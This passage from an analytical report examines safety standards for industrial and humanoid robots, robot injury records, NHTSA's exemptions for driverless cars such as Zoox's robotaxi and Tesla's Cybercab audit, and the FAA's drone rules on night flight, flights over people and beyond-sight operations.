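For these reasons, ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the new edition and stated that only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. A label on the arm does not prove to a buyer that the application is safe, because it leaves out most of what the integrator must assess.

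The 2025 edition requires contact measurements for this method. The integrator makes the robot strike or press a measuring device whose spring and soft covering imitate the body part, then compares the force and pressure with the limits. The procedure calls for testing worst-case situations, but the integrator has to choose the test points. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this takes experience, and suggest simulating the contacts first to find the dangerous points. The limits and the test procedure are in annexes that ISO classes as guidance, although the binding text requires the measurements and refers to the limits.

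The limits may also change. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes newer experiments that measure moving impacts directly and distinguish the point where pain starts from the most pain a person will tolerate. The results show how thresholds vary instead of giving one fixed number for each body region. Better data could justify faster robots in some cases, but somebody would have to decide how much pain is acceptable and for whom. If a committee set a limit at the median pain threshold, half of the people a robot hit at that force would feel pain.

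### What injury records show

It is hard to tell from the injury records whether these changes made factories safer. Layne searched descriptions of US workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", checked each match by hand, and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them, and in 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

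At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. In cases with a description of the work, the person was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence gives little protection to someone who has to go inside it. Layne recommends shutting down and locking off the power before such work. Force limits might have prevented some deaths, but many of these robots did heavy work, such as casting and welding, that a weak arm could not do.

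The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Some of the rise may come from better records, because descriptions could be much longer from 2011 onwards.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency where Layne worked, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne counted over a period two years longer. Layne notes that robots have no clear definition, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that robot injuries have no standard codes.

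The largest set of US data on robot injuries comes from Ohio. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state's compensation claims for keywords and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each description and confirmed that 1,076 of the cases involved robots. About 85% of these needed only medical care or no more than seven days off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%.

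This is encouraging, since companies around the world were installing many more robots each year. But without the number of robots in Ohio, or the hours people worked near them, nobody can calculate an injury rate. The state insurer also covers only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers.

The reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as involving "collaborative applications", but they worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and counted tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. Half of the period also came before the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of robot injuries caused by arms without fences. To test the effect of removing fences, researchers would need injury rates per hour for similar work with and without them.

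The severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA are more useful for designing safeguards. Suresh and colleagues cite a study that found 77 robot-related incidents in these reports between 2015 and 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of the reports, calls for guards that detect individual limbs and for measures to prevent finger amputations. A scanner near the floor can detect a worker's legs but miss a hand that reaches in at waist height. The analysis also found that the reports needed more detail.

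*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. This figure is also a total, not a rate.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The last resort for stopping a fixed arm is to cut its power. The arm coasts or brakes to a standstill and stays there without electricity or software. A humanoid robot balances by continually adjusting its joints, so cutting its power while it walks makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency stop. Reviewers would normally count the emergency stop as existing protection, but on a walking humanoid it creates a new hazard.

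Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". They built a work cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell and a light curtain guarded the open side. When something crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent a radio signal that told the robot to stop and stand still with its power on.

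Engineers can estimate the reliability of the curtain and the controller with established methods. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the switches that cut the power are estimated to fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. No such estimate exists for the software that keeps the humanoid upright, and the humanoid's onboard computer is not safety-rated.

A gentler stop takes longer, but an abrupt one can knock the robot off balance. Stopping time also depends on when the signal arrives. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the signal. Including delays in sensing and communication, Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds.

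In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m, more than the width of the cell. The calculation must also include the robot's own walking, which may bring it towards the person. The separation formula doesn't account for falls, and a falling robot can hit someone about as far away as it is tall.

The Siemens team also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that a controlled stop is possible. But even if the trials were independent and equally difficult, the chance of a fall could still be as high as about 22% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

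Another approach is to predict whether the robot could stop safely at any given moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network trained to do this for a particular stopping routine and demonstrated on a real G1. The network can trigger the routine before the robot reaches a position from which it can no longer stop without falling. This could prevent some falls, but Ding and colleagues point out that a prediction learned from data does not provide the failure rate that certification requires.

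### The draft standard for balancing robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 counts arms mounted on mobile platforms as industrial robots, but excludes the hazards of moving around. A proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, says that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots and that another robot standard does not cover industrial workplaces. It adds that companies already use these robots.

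The new standard is ISO 25785-1. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, under review by the responsible committee and still open to changes in its requirements. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and describes a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

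The ISO draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they move on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It deals with significant hazards in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces.

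Novanta expects performance rules rather than prescriptive ones. For example, a requirement to "stop safely" would need a test that covers a robot mid-step, carrying a load or recovering from a push, because a robot that stops safely while standing on two feet may still fall in those situations.

China is moving faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They mainly concern performance and compatibility, but they also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. With a response time of 1.1 seconds, a robot at that speed would travel at most 0.55 m before it stopped. But a person could still walk 1.76 m in that time, and the robot could still fall.

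On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory humanoid robot standards. One would cover ethical design, and the others would cover areas including mechanical and electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

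## Exempting driverless cars from rules written for human drivers

An employer decides who may come near a factory robot, but cars use roads that are open to everyone. In the United States, the federal and state governments divide responsibility for car safety.

The federal government is responsible for the vehicle, and the states are responsible for the driver. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), a manufacturer generally may not make a car for sale unless it meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). Manufacturers certify this themselves, and NHTSA investigates if a car appears not to comply. States test people's eyesight, knowledge of traffic law and driving before issuing a licence, and can take it away.

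Federal vehicle standards are written on the assumption that a licensed driver is at the wheel. FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard, specifies how well a car must stop, but not when to brake. When software replaces the driver, it makes that decision, yet no federal standard covers the decision and the software does not have to pass a driving test. Some states require permits for driverless cars, but these are not a national standard of competence.

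The federal standards also require equipment that nobody in a driverless car would use, such as a brake pedal and mirrors. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, points out that many of the standards are written for vehicles with human drivers, fixed seats and mechanical controls. A company that wants to build a car without a driver's seat can ask for an exemption, wait for NHTSA to change the standards, or certify that the car already complies.

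### How a Part 555 exemption works

Part 555 of the federal transport regulations lets NHTSA exempt a manufacturer from particular standards for a limited time. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes the four legal grounds for an exemption.

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Longest production period | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and compliance would cause substantial hardship. Only makers of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year qualify. | 3 years | No fixed number |
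| New safety feature | The exemption helps to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard requires | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption helps to develop or test the vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles |
| Equal overall safety | The standard would keep a vehicle off the market that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles |

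The manufacturer must also persuade NHTSA that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments, and then publishes its decision with reasons. Applicants can ask to keep parts of their evidence confidential, in which case the public comments on a redacted version.

The word "overall" in the last ground allows trade-offs. The applicant gives test results showing how far the vehicle falls short of a standard, then describes other features that make up for it. Under Koopman and Widen's definition of safety, a system must meet every constraint, so other features could not make up for the shortfall.

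The two-year limit applies only to building exempt vehicles. They can still be driven after the exemption expires, but its terms apply to each vehicle for the rest of its life. The cap limits how many vehicles the company adds each year, not the size of its fleet, so a company that built 2,500 cars a year and renewed its exemption once could have 10,000 on the road after four years. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

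### Zoox's path to an exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In July 2022, the company announced that it had self-certified the vehicle. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 (Korosec, 2025, *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*).

NHTSA held that the standards require a car to have certain hand and foot controls, and aids to visibility such as wipers and mirrors, even if software does all the driving. Zoox maintained in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that such a car does not need a driver's seat or some of the manual controls. Zoox still asked for an exemption to end the dispute.

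NHTSA granted that exemption on 4 August 2025 under a separate power that covers research and demonstrations. Until that April, the agency had used this power only for imported vehicles. NHTSA also closed its investigation and required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards. The two sides settled their dispute without a court ruling on whose reading was correct.

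In its letter, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions for the demonstration. Zoox could not keep any fares. Its cars could use only roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 45 mph around Las Vegas. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency.

Some of these conditions covered tasks a driver would have done. Either the software or a remote assistant had to be able to sound a horn audible from 200 feet away. Zoox also had to have staff who could travel to a stranded car and move it out of the way.

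Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the first one. NHTSA asked for comments the following March and received 120. It announced its approval on 30 July 2026, and the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law-firm analysis, describes it as the first Part 555 exemption for an automated passenger vehicle without manual controls. Automotive Dive reports that the startup Nuro received an exemption in 2020 for a slow delivery vehicle that carried no passengers. General Motors sought one in 2022 for its Cruise robotaxis but later abandoned the business.

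### The eight standards and the conditions

The commercial exemption releases Zoox from parts of eight standards. For example, the car must still have brakes, but it doesn't need a brake pedal. NHTSA also intends to change most of these standards for all manufacturers, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| FMVSS | Subject | Plan to amend it, as of July 2026 |
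|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Announced |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Announced |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 201 | Protecting occupants who strike the interior | Announced (sun visors and warning labels) |
| 205 | Window glass and other glazing | Not listed |
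| 208 | Protecting occupants in a crash | Announced (sun visors and warning labels) |

The exemption allows Zoox to charge for rides, subject to state and local approval, but not to sell the cars to the public. Baker Donelson and a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) describe the main conditions:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
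- The cars may not drive in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must publish maps of where the cars operate and tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- Every month, Zoox must report events such as disengagements of the automated driving system (ADS), lane departures and traffic citations. Crashes and other incidents have their own deadlines, and those reports include video and police records.
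- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission to operate, and it can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent danger.

An order to stop a whole fleet should let the cars pull off the road first where they safely can, because robotaxis obstructed the fire crews in San Francisco by halting in traffic.

NHTSA sets the operating conditions in a separate document, called an operational authorization, which it can replace without reopening the exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set one list of terms for a vehicle's whole life. It found this impractical for automated cars, which may start on a few slow streets and later become capable of much more. A company can now start under a narrow authorization and later ask for one that covers new places or capabilities. NHTSA can also tighten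 the terms when a safety problem appears.

This arrangement lets NHTSA review what the cars can do now instead of guessing what they might do in two years. However, the baseline could move with each expansion if NHTSA compares it only with the previous authorization. The public had a chance to comment on the exemption itself, but NHTSA promises only to publish later authorizations.

### A safety test that leaves out the driving

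When NHTSA granted the exemption, it said that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as adding that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption.

NHTSA's test compares the exempt vehicle with one that meets every standard. Those standards contain nothing about how well a vehicle drives itself, so the exempt vehicle has nothing to match on that point.

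The comparison can miss delays in detecting a hazard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at 30 mph, a compliant car stops within 12 m once its brakes engage and an exempt car stops within 11 m. The exempt car has the shorter braking distance, but if its software detects a pedestrian one second later than an attentive driver would, it travels another 13.4 m before braking. It then stops 12.4 m beyond where the compliant car would have stopped.

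Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Reuters that the Zoox vehicle's systems perform better than those of a compliant vehicle. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The law lets NHTSA pursue that aim by setting any exemption terms it considers appropriate, and it requires the agency to find that an exemption is in the public interest.

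The operating conditions do address some hazards directly. For example, barring a car from driving in heavy rain prevents crashes caused by rain obscuring its sensors, provided the car recognises the weather in time. The monthly reports can reveal a pattern of near misses before anybody dies. For the 2025 demonstration, Zoox also had to report sudden braking and every time a car was stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. It also had to report each vehicle's monthly mileage, which the general crash-reporting order does not require.

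These conditions restrict where and when the cars drive and let NHTSA learn afterwards what went wrong, but they provide no equivalent to the pass mark in a driving test. None of the main conditions limits how often a car may fail to give way to a pedestrian or sets how quickly it must react to one. Remote assistants can help a car that has recognised it is stuck, but they may not have time to correct one that has overlooked somebody in the road.

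NHTSA's guidance suggests that applicants submit a description of the driving software's operational design domain (ODD), the distance the system has driven, past injuries, and information on the company's safety case. Applicants must explain how the vehicle departs from each standard, but the information about the software is optional. Most will probably provide it anyway, because leaving it out risks delay or refusal. However, NHTSA has no published threshold for judging it.

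If the conditions are meant to oversee automated driving, they also apply to the wrong group of vehicles. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet every standard, so its maker doesn't need an exemption and isn't subject to the conditions NHTSA attaches to one. Two cars with identical software could therefore face very different federal oversight because one has manual controls, even if nobody uses them.

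All driverless cars can still be recalled. In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars because the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during emergencies. NHTSA reports that following up on crash reports contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, involving both automated driving and driver-assistance systems. But recalls usually come only after problems have appeared on the road.

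### Changing the standards for everybody

If NHTSA amends the standards, a company will no longer need an exemption to leave out a brake pedal. Several of the proposals are easy to justify. FMVSS No. 102 requires a display that shows the driver which gear the car is in, and NHTSA proposes to drop this requirement for automated vehicles without manual controls. FMVSS No. 110 requires a label about tyres and loads on the driver's side. Under the proposal, a car without a driver's side would carry the label on the left.

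A car without a brake pedal must still be able to stop, so an exception to the brake standard would not be enough. NHTSA proposes separate requirements and test procedures for vehicles with and without manual controls. The agency says all of these amendments would maintain the level of safety performance that the current standards require.

An exemption is harder to accept for FMVSS Nos. 103 and 104, which cover clearing the windscreen. NHTSA would exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from both, reasoning that defrosters and wipers exist to let a person see the road. A driverless car also has to detect the road in rain and frost, using cameras and other sensors, but the exemption does not by itself require the manufacturer to keep those sensors clear.

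In the notation for specification gaps, driving blind in rain belongs to *A*, the hazards that the old rule prevented. For Zoox, the ban on driving in bad weather also puts this hazard in *R*, the hazards that a replacement covers. A company that certified a similar car under the amended standards would not have to accept that ban, so the hazard would be in the gap unless a state rule or a new federal standard covered it. The manufacturer would still have good commercial reasons to keep its sensors clean, and NHTSA could order a recall if it did not.

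As of September 2026, none of these changes had taken effect. NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings and hoped to finish them in the coming months, but stressed that the existing standards applied until then. The agency has said that individual vehicles may no longer need exemptions once the rulemakings are complete. Newly certified models would then not be subject to the operating conditions that come with an exemption, even if NHTSA had not yet written a standard for automated driving.

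### Tesla's self-certified Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard, the approach Zoox tried in 2022, and that it planned to expand to other places.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. It covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining the technical data and reasoning behind the certification, including the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

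Whether a driverless car breaks a rule may depend on how the rule is worded. Suppose, to simplify, that one rule reads "every car must have a brake pedal" and another reads "the driver must be able to see the gear display". A car without a pedal clearly breaks the first rule. Whether a car without a driver breaks the second is open to dispute, because the rule might not apply to it. Zoox's earlier argument relied on this kind of ambiguity.

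Self-certification has a large commercial advantage over an exemption. An exemption would cap Tesla at 2,500 cars a year, but according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, Elon Musk's strategy for the company depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. A company that certifies its own car also avoids conditions like those NHTSA attached to Zoox's exemption.

NHTSA's statement in the Zoox decision may help Tesla. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that the statement confirms the driving system's performance is not central to meeting the standards. On that view, the audit can cover whether the Cybercab has the required equipment or a valid reason for leaving it out, but not whether Tesla's camera-based software drives well enough. NHTSA could still investigate the software as a possible safety defect.

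Losing the argument may also matter less than it once did. Zoox kept its cars on the road during its dispute, and NHTSA then exempted all of them. An interim rule announced in July 2026 makes a similar outcome easier for other companies. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers can now start production before they receive a Part 555 exemption, which can later cover the vehicles already built. Previously, a company that built early risked owning cars it could not use commercially. If NHTSA rejected Tesla's certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption, though the yearly cap would still apply.

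NHTSA gave Tesla until 30 October to submit sworn answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla aimed to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla had answered the agency's 21 questions by 6 November, but that the public version of its response contained no information. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Tesla interprets the standards the way Zoox did before Zoox stopped defending that interpretation.

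### Permission before a competence standard

The argument for changing the equipment rules is limited but strong, because much of the equipment serves only a human driver. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported Zoox's application and argued that outdated regulations hamper the development and deployment of new vehicles. Rewriting the rules for everyone would also be fairer than favouring companies that can afford a long application.

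Driverless cars can already operate under the equipment rules written for human drivers. Waymo built its record in converted conventional cars. The rules mainly hold back purpose-built designs such as Zoox's, so the lives that automated driving might save are only a modest reason to relax the rules quickly. The case would be stronger if purpose-built cars were safer than converted ones, or cheap enough for driverless cars to replace many more human drivers.

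Cathy Chase, head of the campaign group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet that they're safe" and that somebody seems to have biased the process in favour of mass deployment. Her first claim is too sweeping, since Waymo's researchers found that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on similar streets. But Waymo's record is not evidence of how well Zoox's or Tesla's software drives. If each of Zoox's 105 cars had driven 50,000 miles without a death, that would only support an upper limit of about 57 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of about 1.2. The exemption would let Zoox add up to 5,000 cars, nearly 48 times its fleet when it was granted.

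Transport unions also opposed an exemption, in the Transportation Trades Department's *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). NHTSA's Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers in the same month that the agency approved Zoox's application. Robotaxis had also driven around stopped school buses and into construction zones. A brake pedal would not have prevented any of this, so critics want a standard for how the cars drive.

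NHTSA began work on such a standard on 10 March 2026. US law makes this difficult because a federal standard must be practicable and state its requirements in objective terms. A manufacturer must be able to test whether its vehicle passes. Stopping distance is straightforward to test, but to test driving, NHTSA would have to choose particular situations, and software that handles all of them might still fail in others.

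The UN rules adopted in June 2026 avoid part of this problem by relying on a safety case and audits of the manufacturer. The United States voted for them, but a safety case requires an assessor's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with an objective pass or fail. In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. This could give the public more information, but a company with weak evidence could stay out.

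In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to the engineering society SAE to speed up the performance standard. The partnership will gather data and expert advice, and Zoox's monthly reports are also meant to contribute. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. If the consortium works for three full years from the announcement, it will finish about six months after that.

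The equipment amendments could therefore take effect two years or more before any test of driving competence. NHTSA could make both take effect together, but companies would have to rely on capped exemptions in the meantime. It could also let the amendments take effect first and rely on recalls and crash reports, which is roughly how it oversees driverless cars with steering wheels today. This second option would be easier to defend for a company with a long record of safe driving than for one that has just started.

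Congress could resolve this by giving NHTSA more authority, but it has not done so. A draft House bill from May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case showing that an automated commercial vehicle, such as a truck, is at least as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver. The equivalence test in Part 555 lacks that comparison. The safety case would cover the ODD, cybersecurity, and skills such as detecting pedestrians and coming to a safe stop. According to Baker Donelson, efforts in Congress to update the federal rules appear to have stalled for now.

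## Drones: from individual waivers to a general rule

While NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates drones in the United States, started with a restrictive rule written for drones and has been loosening it since. That rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016. It let people fly a drone for work without special permission if the drone weighed less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and they flew it in daylight or twilight, within the pilot's sight, and not over bystanders.

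Each limit addressed a hazard. Drone pilots must give way to all other aircraft, and they avoid collisions mainly by watching, so they have to keep the drone in sight. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2019) explains that darkness makes distances hard to judge. If someone stares at a single light on a dark night, it may also appear to move. The weight limit restricts how hard a drone can hit an aircraft or a person, and keeping the drone away from bystanders makes it less likely to fall on one.

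### How waivers led to the 2021 rule

An operator can ask the FAA to waive one of these limits by describing the planned flights and proposing conditions that would make them safe, such as extra lights or trained observers. The FAA grants the waiver if it finds that the operation would be safe under those conditions. This test applies to one operation at a time, not to the combined effect of all the waivers in force.

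By the end of 2017, the FAA had received 4,837 requests for waivers to fly at night. It had granted 1,233 and refused 2,256, mostly because the applications lacked necessary information. The FAA had received no reports of accidents under the night waivers, and in 2019 it proposed allowing night flights without a waiver. Pilots would need training on night flying, and the drone would need an anti-collision light visible for three miles. The agency considered pilot knowledge and lighting the most important conditions in the waivers.

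It also cited a trial in which the railway company BNSF flew a drone and a crewed aircraft in the same area. The pilots spotted each other's aircraft more easily at night than by day because the lights stood out against the dark sky.

The accident record is limited evidence of safety because the FAA reported the number of waivers but not the number of flights. With no reported accidents, the record would support an upper limit of about one accident in 41,000 flights if each waiver covered 100 flights, but only one in 4,100 if each covered ten. The record also comes from the quarter of applications that the FAA approved, whereas a general rule also covers operators who would not have obtained a waiver.

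For flights over people, the FAA had granted only nine waivers, so it relied on limiting the injury a falling drone could cause. Its 2019 proposal had three categories:

- **Category 1:** drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 g), with no further design requirements.
- **Category 2:** heavier drones that would injure a person less severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, roughly that of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m. They could not have exposed propellers that cut skin.
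- **Category 3:** drones with a higher limit of 25 foot-pounds, which could not fly over open-air crowds.

An advisory committee had assumed that any drone might fail and fall, without estimating how often this would happen. The categories therefore limit the severity of an injury but not the number of injuries. The FAA acknowledged that many more flights would add some risk, even if the probability of injury on each flight was small.

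The agency also considered the two relaxations together, which reviewers often fail to do. It noted that manufacturers would have to include the weight of an anti-collision light when they calculated the force of an impact. It concluded that darkness would not otherwise change the risk to people below. That conclusion is reasonable for how severe an injury would be, but at night a pilot may be more likely to fly into a wire or fail to see somebody walking under the drone.

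The FAA amended Part 107 in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

### What would replace the watching pilot

Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight still requires a waiver or exemption. The largest waiver covers 377 square miles and belongs to the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, according to the trade site DroneXL. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a rule that would make these flights routine. Drones would generally stay below 400 feet, and several safeguards would together replace the pilot's visual monitoring.

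The first is a choice between two kinds of authorization. A company could get a permit fairly quickly for lower-risk flights, within the limits below. Larger drones, larger fleets or flights over more people would require a certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight and a formal safety management system. The figures come from a law-firm summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). Population density is rated from Category 1 (remote areas) to Category 5 (the centres of major cities). These categories are separate from the injury categories in Part 107.

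| Use under a permit | Maximum weight | Drones active at once | Highest population density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb | 100 | Category 3 |
| Surveying from the air | 110 lb | 25 | Category 3 |
| Public services, such as policing | 110 lb | 25 | Category 3 |
| Farming | 1,320 lb | 10 | Category 1 |

The maximum weight of 1,320 pounds (600 kg) is 24 times the Part 107 limit. At the proposed maximum speed of 87 knots (100 mph), a drone that heavy would have about as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 63 mph. Delivery drones would need a certificate to exceed 55 pounds, and farming permits would allow the heaviest drones only where few people live.

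This protects people on the ground, but population density is a poor guide to the risk of a collision in the air. Crop-spraying planes fly low over the same thinly populated farmland where the heaviest drones could operate.

Responsibility would also move from the pilot to the company. DRONELIFE explains that waivers had to be in one person's name, which made them awkward for company-wide operations. Under Part 108, a company would hold the permit or certificate and be responsible for its staff's training. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a supervisor responsible for overall safety and a flight coordinator who can intervene, neither of whom would need a pilot's certificate. According to DroneXL (2025), the FAA considered certification inconsistent with the operations it had in mind because most flights would be autonomous.

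Traffic service providers would keep drones apart by checking planned flights for conflicts and monitoring whether each drone kept to its plan. Companies could hire a provider or qualify as one themselves. The FAA says these services could also help separate drones from crewed aircraft. However, in an analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association describes the service as only for separating drones from each other and as incompatible with air traffic control technology.

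Each drone would also need a system to detect and avoid other aircraft, but in most places that system would have to detect only aircraft that broadcast their position. Many aircraft do this with a transmitter called ADS-B Out, and the proposal would also accept a simpler portable beacon.

### Who gives way to whom

Under the proposal, drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft by default. The main exception is that a drone would have to yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists three other exceptions, which protect aircraft even if they aren't broadcasting. The table compares the duty to yield with the duty to detect.

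| Where the silent aircraft is | Which must yield? | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| In Class B or C airspace, around busy airports | Drone | Yes |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

At a small rural airport, a drone would therefore have to yield to an aircraft it might be unable to detect. A separate requirement not to interfere with airport traffic should keep most drones away. Despite the exceptions, drones would keep right of way in "shielded areas" close to structures such as power lines, according to the pilots' association AOPA (2025).

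Suppose a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter is flying low over a farm, and a survey drone approaches from the opposite direction. Under Part 107, somebody would be watching the drone and would have to move it out of the plane's way. Under the proposed rule, the encounter could go as follows:

1. The traffic service has compared the drone's route with those of other drones, but it has no information about the plane.
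2. The drone's detection system receives no signal from the plane, so the drone continues on its course.
3. The plane's pilot has to yield. The drone carries a light, but the proposal bans it from transmitting ADS-B Out, so it does not appear on a cockpit display that relies on those signals.
4. If the plane is flying at 100 knots and the drone at 60, a pilot who spots the drone 400 m away has less than five seconds to avoid it.

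The pilot may never see the drone, though a 1,320-pound drone would be easier to see than a small one. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. The chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly.

If the pilot sees the drone 10% of the time, neither side reacts in 900 of every 1,000 encounters on a collision course. A sensor on the drone that detected silent aircraft 90% of the time would reduce this to 90, if its failures were independent of the pilot's.

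The proposal addresses the hazard by requiring the pilot to yield, so this is not strictly a specification gap. But that requirement protects people only if the pilot can see the drone.

A broken transmitter could be even more dangerous, because the pilot would expect drones to yield, but the drones would receive no signal and keep going. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026, it asked whether portable beacons could warn their users of a failure.

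### The dispute between pilots and drone operators

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA counted discussed right of way. AOPA argues that the more manoeuvrable aircraft should yield, as it must under existing rules, and many drones can stop and hover. It wants every drone flying beyond its operator's sight to be able to detect all aircraft, in all airspace. AOPA does not oppose routine flights of this kind and supports developing cheap beacons, but it does not want a pilot's right of way to depend on carrying one.

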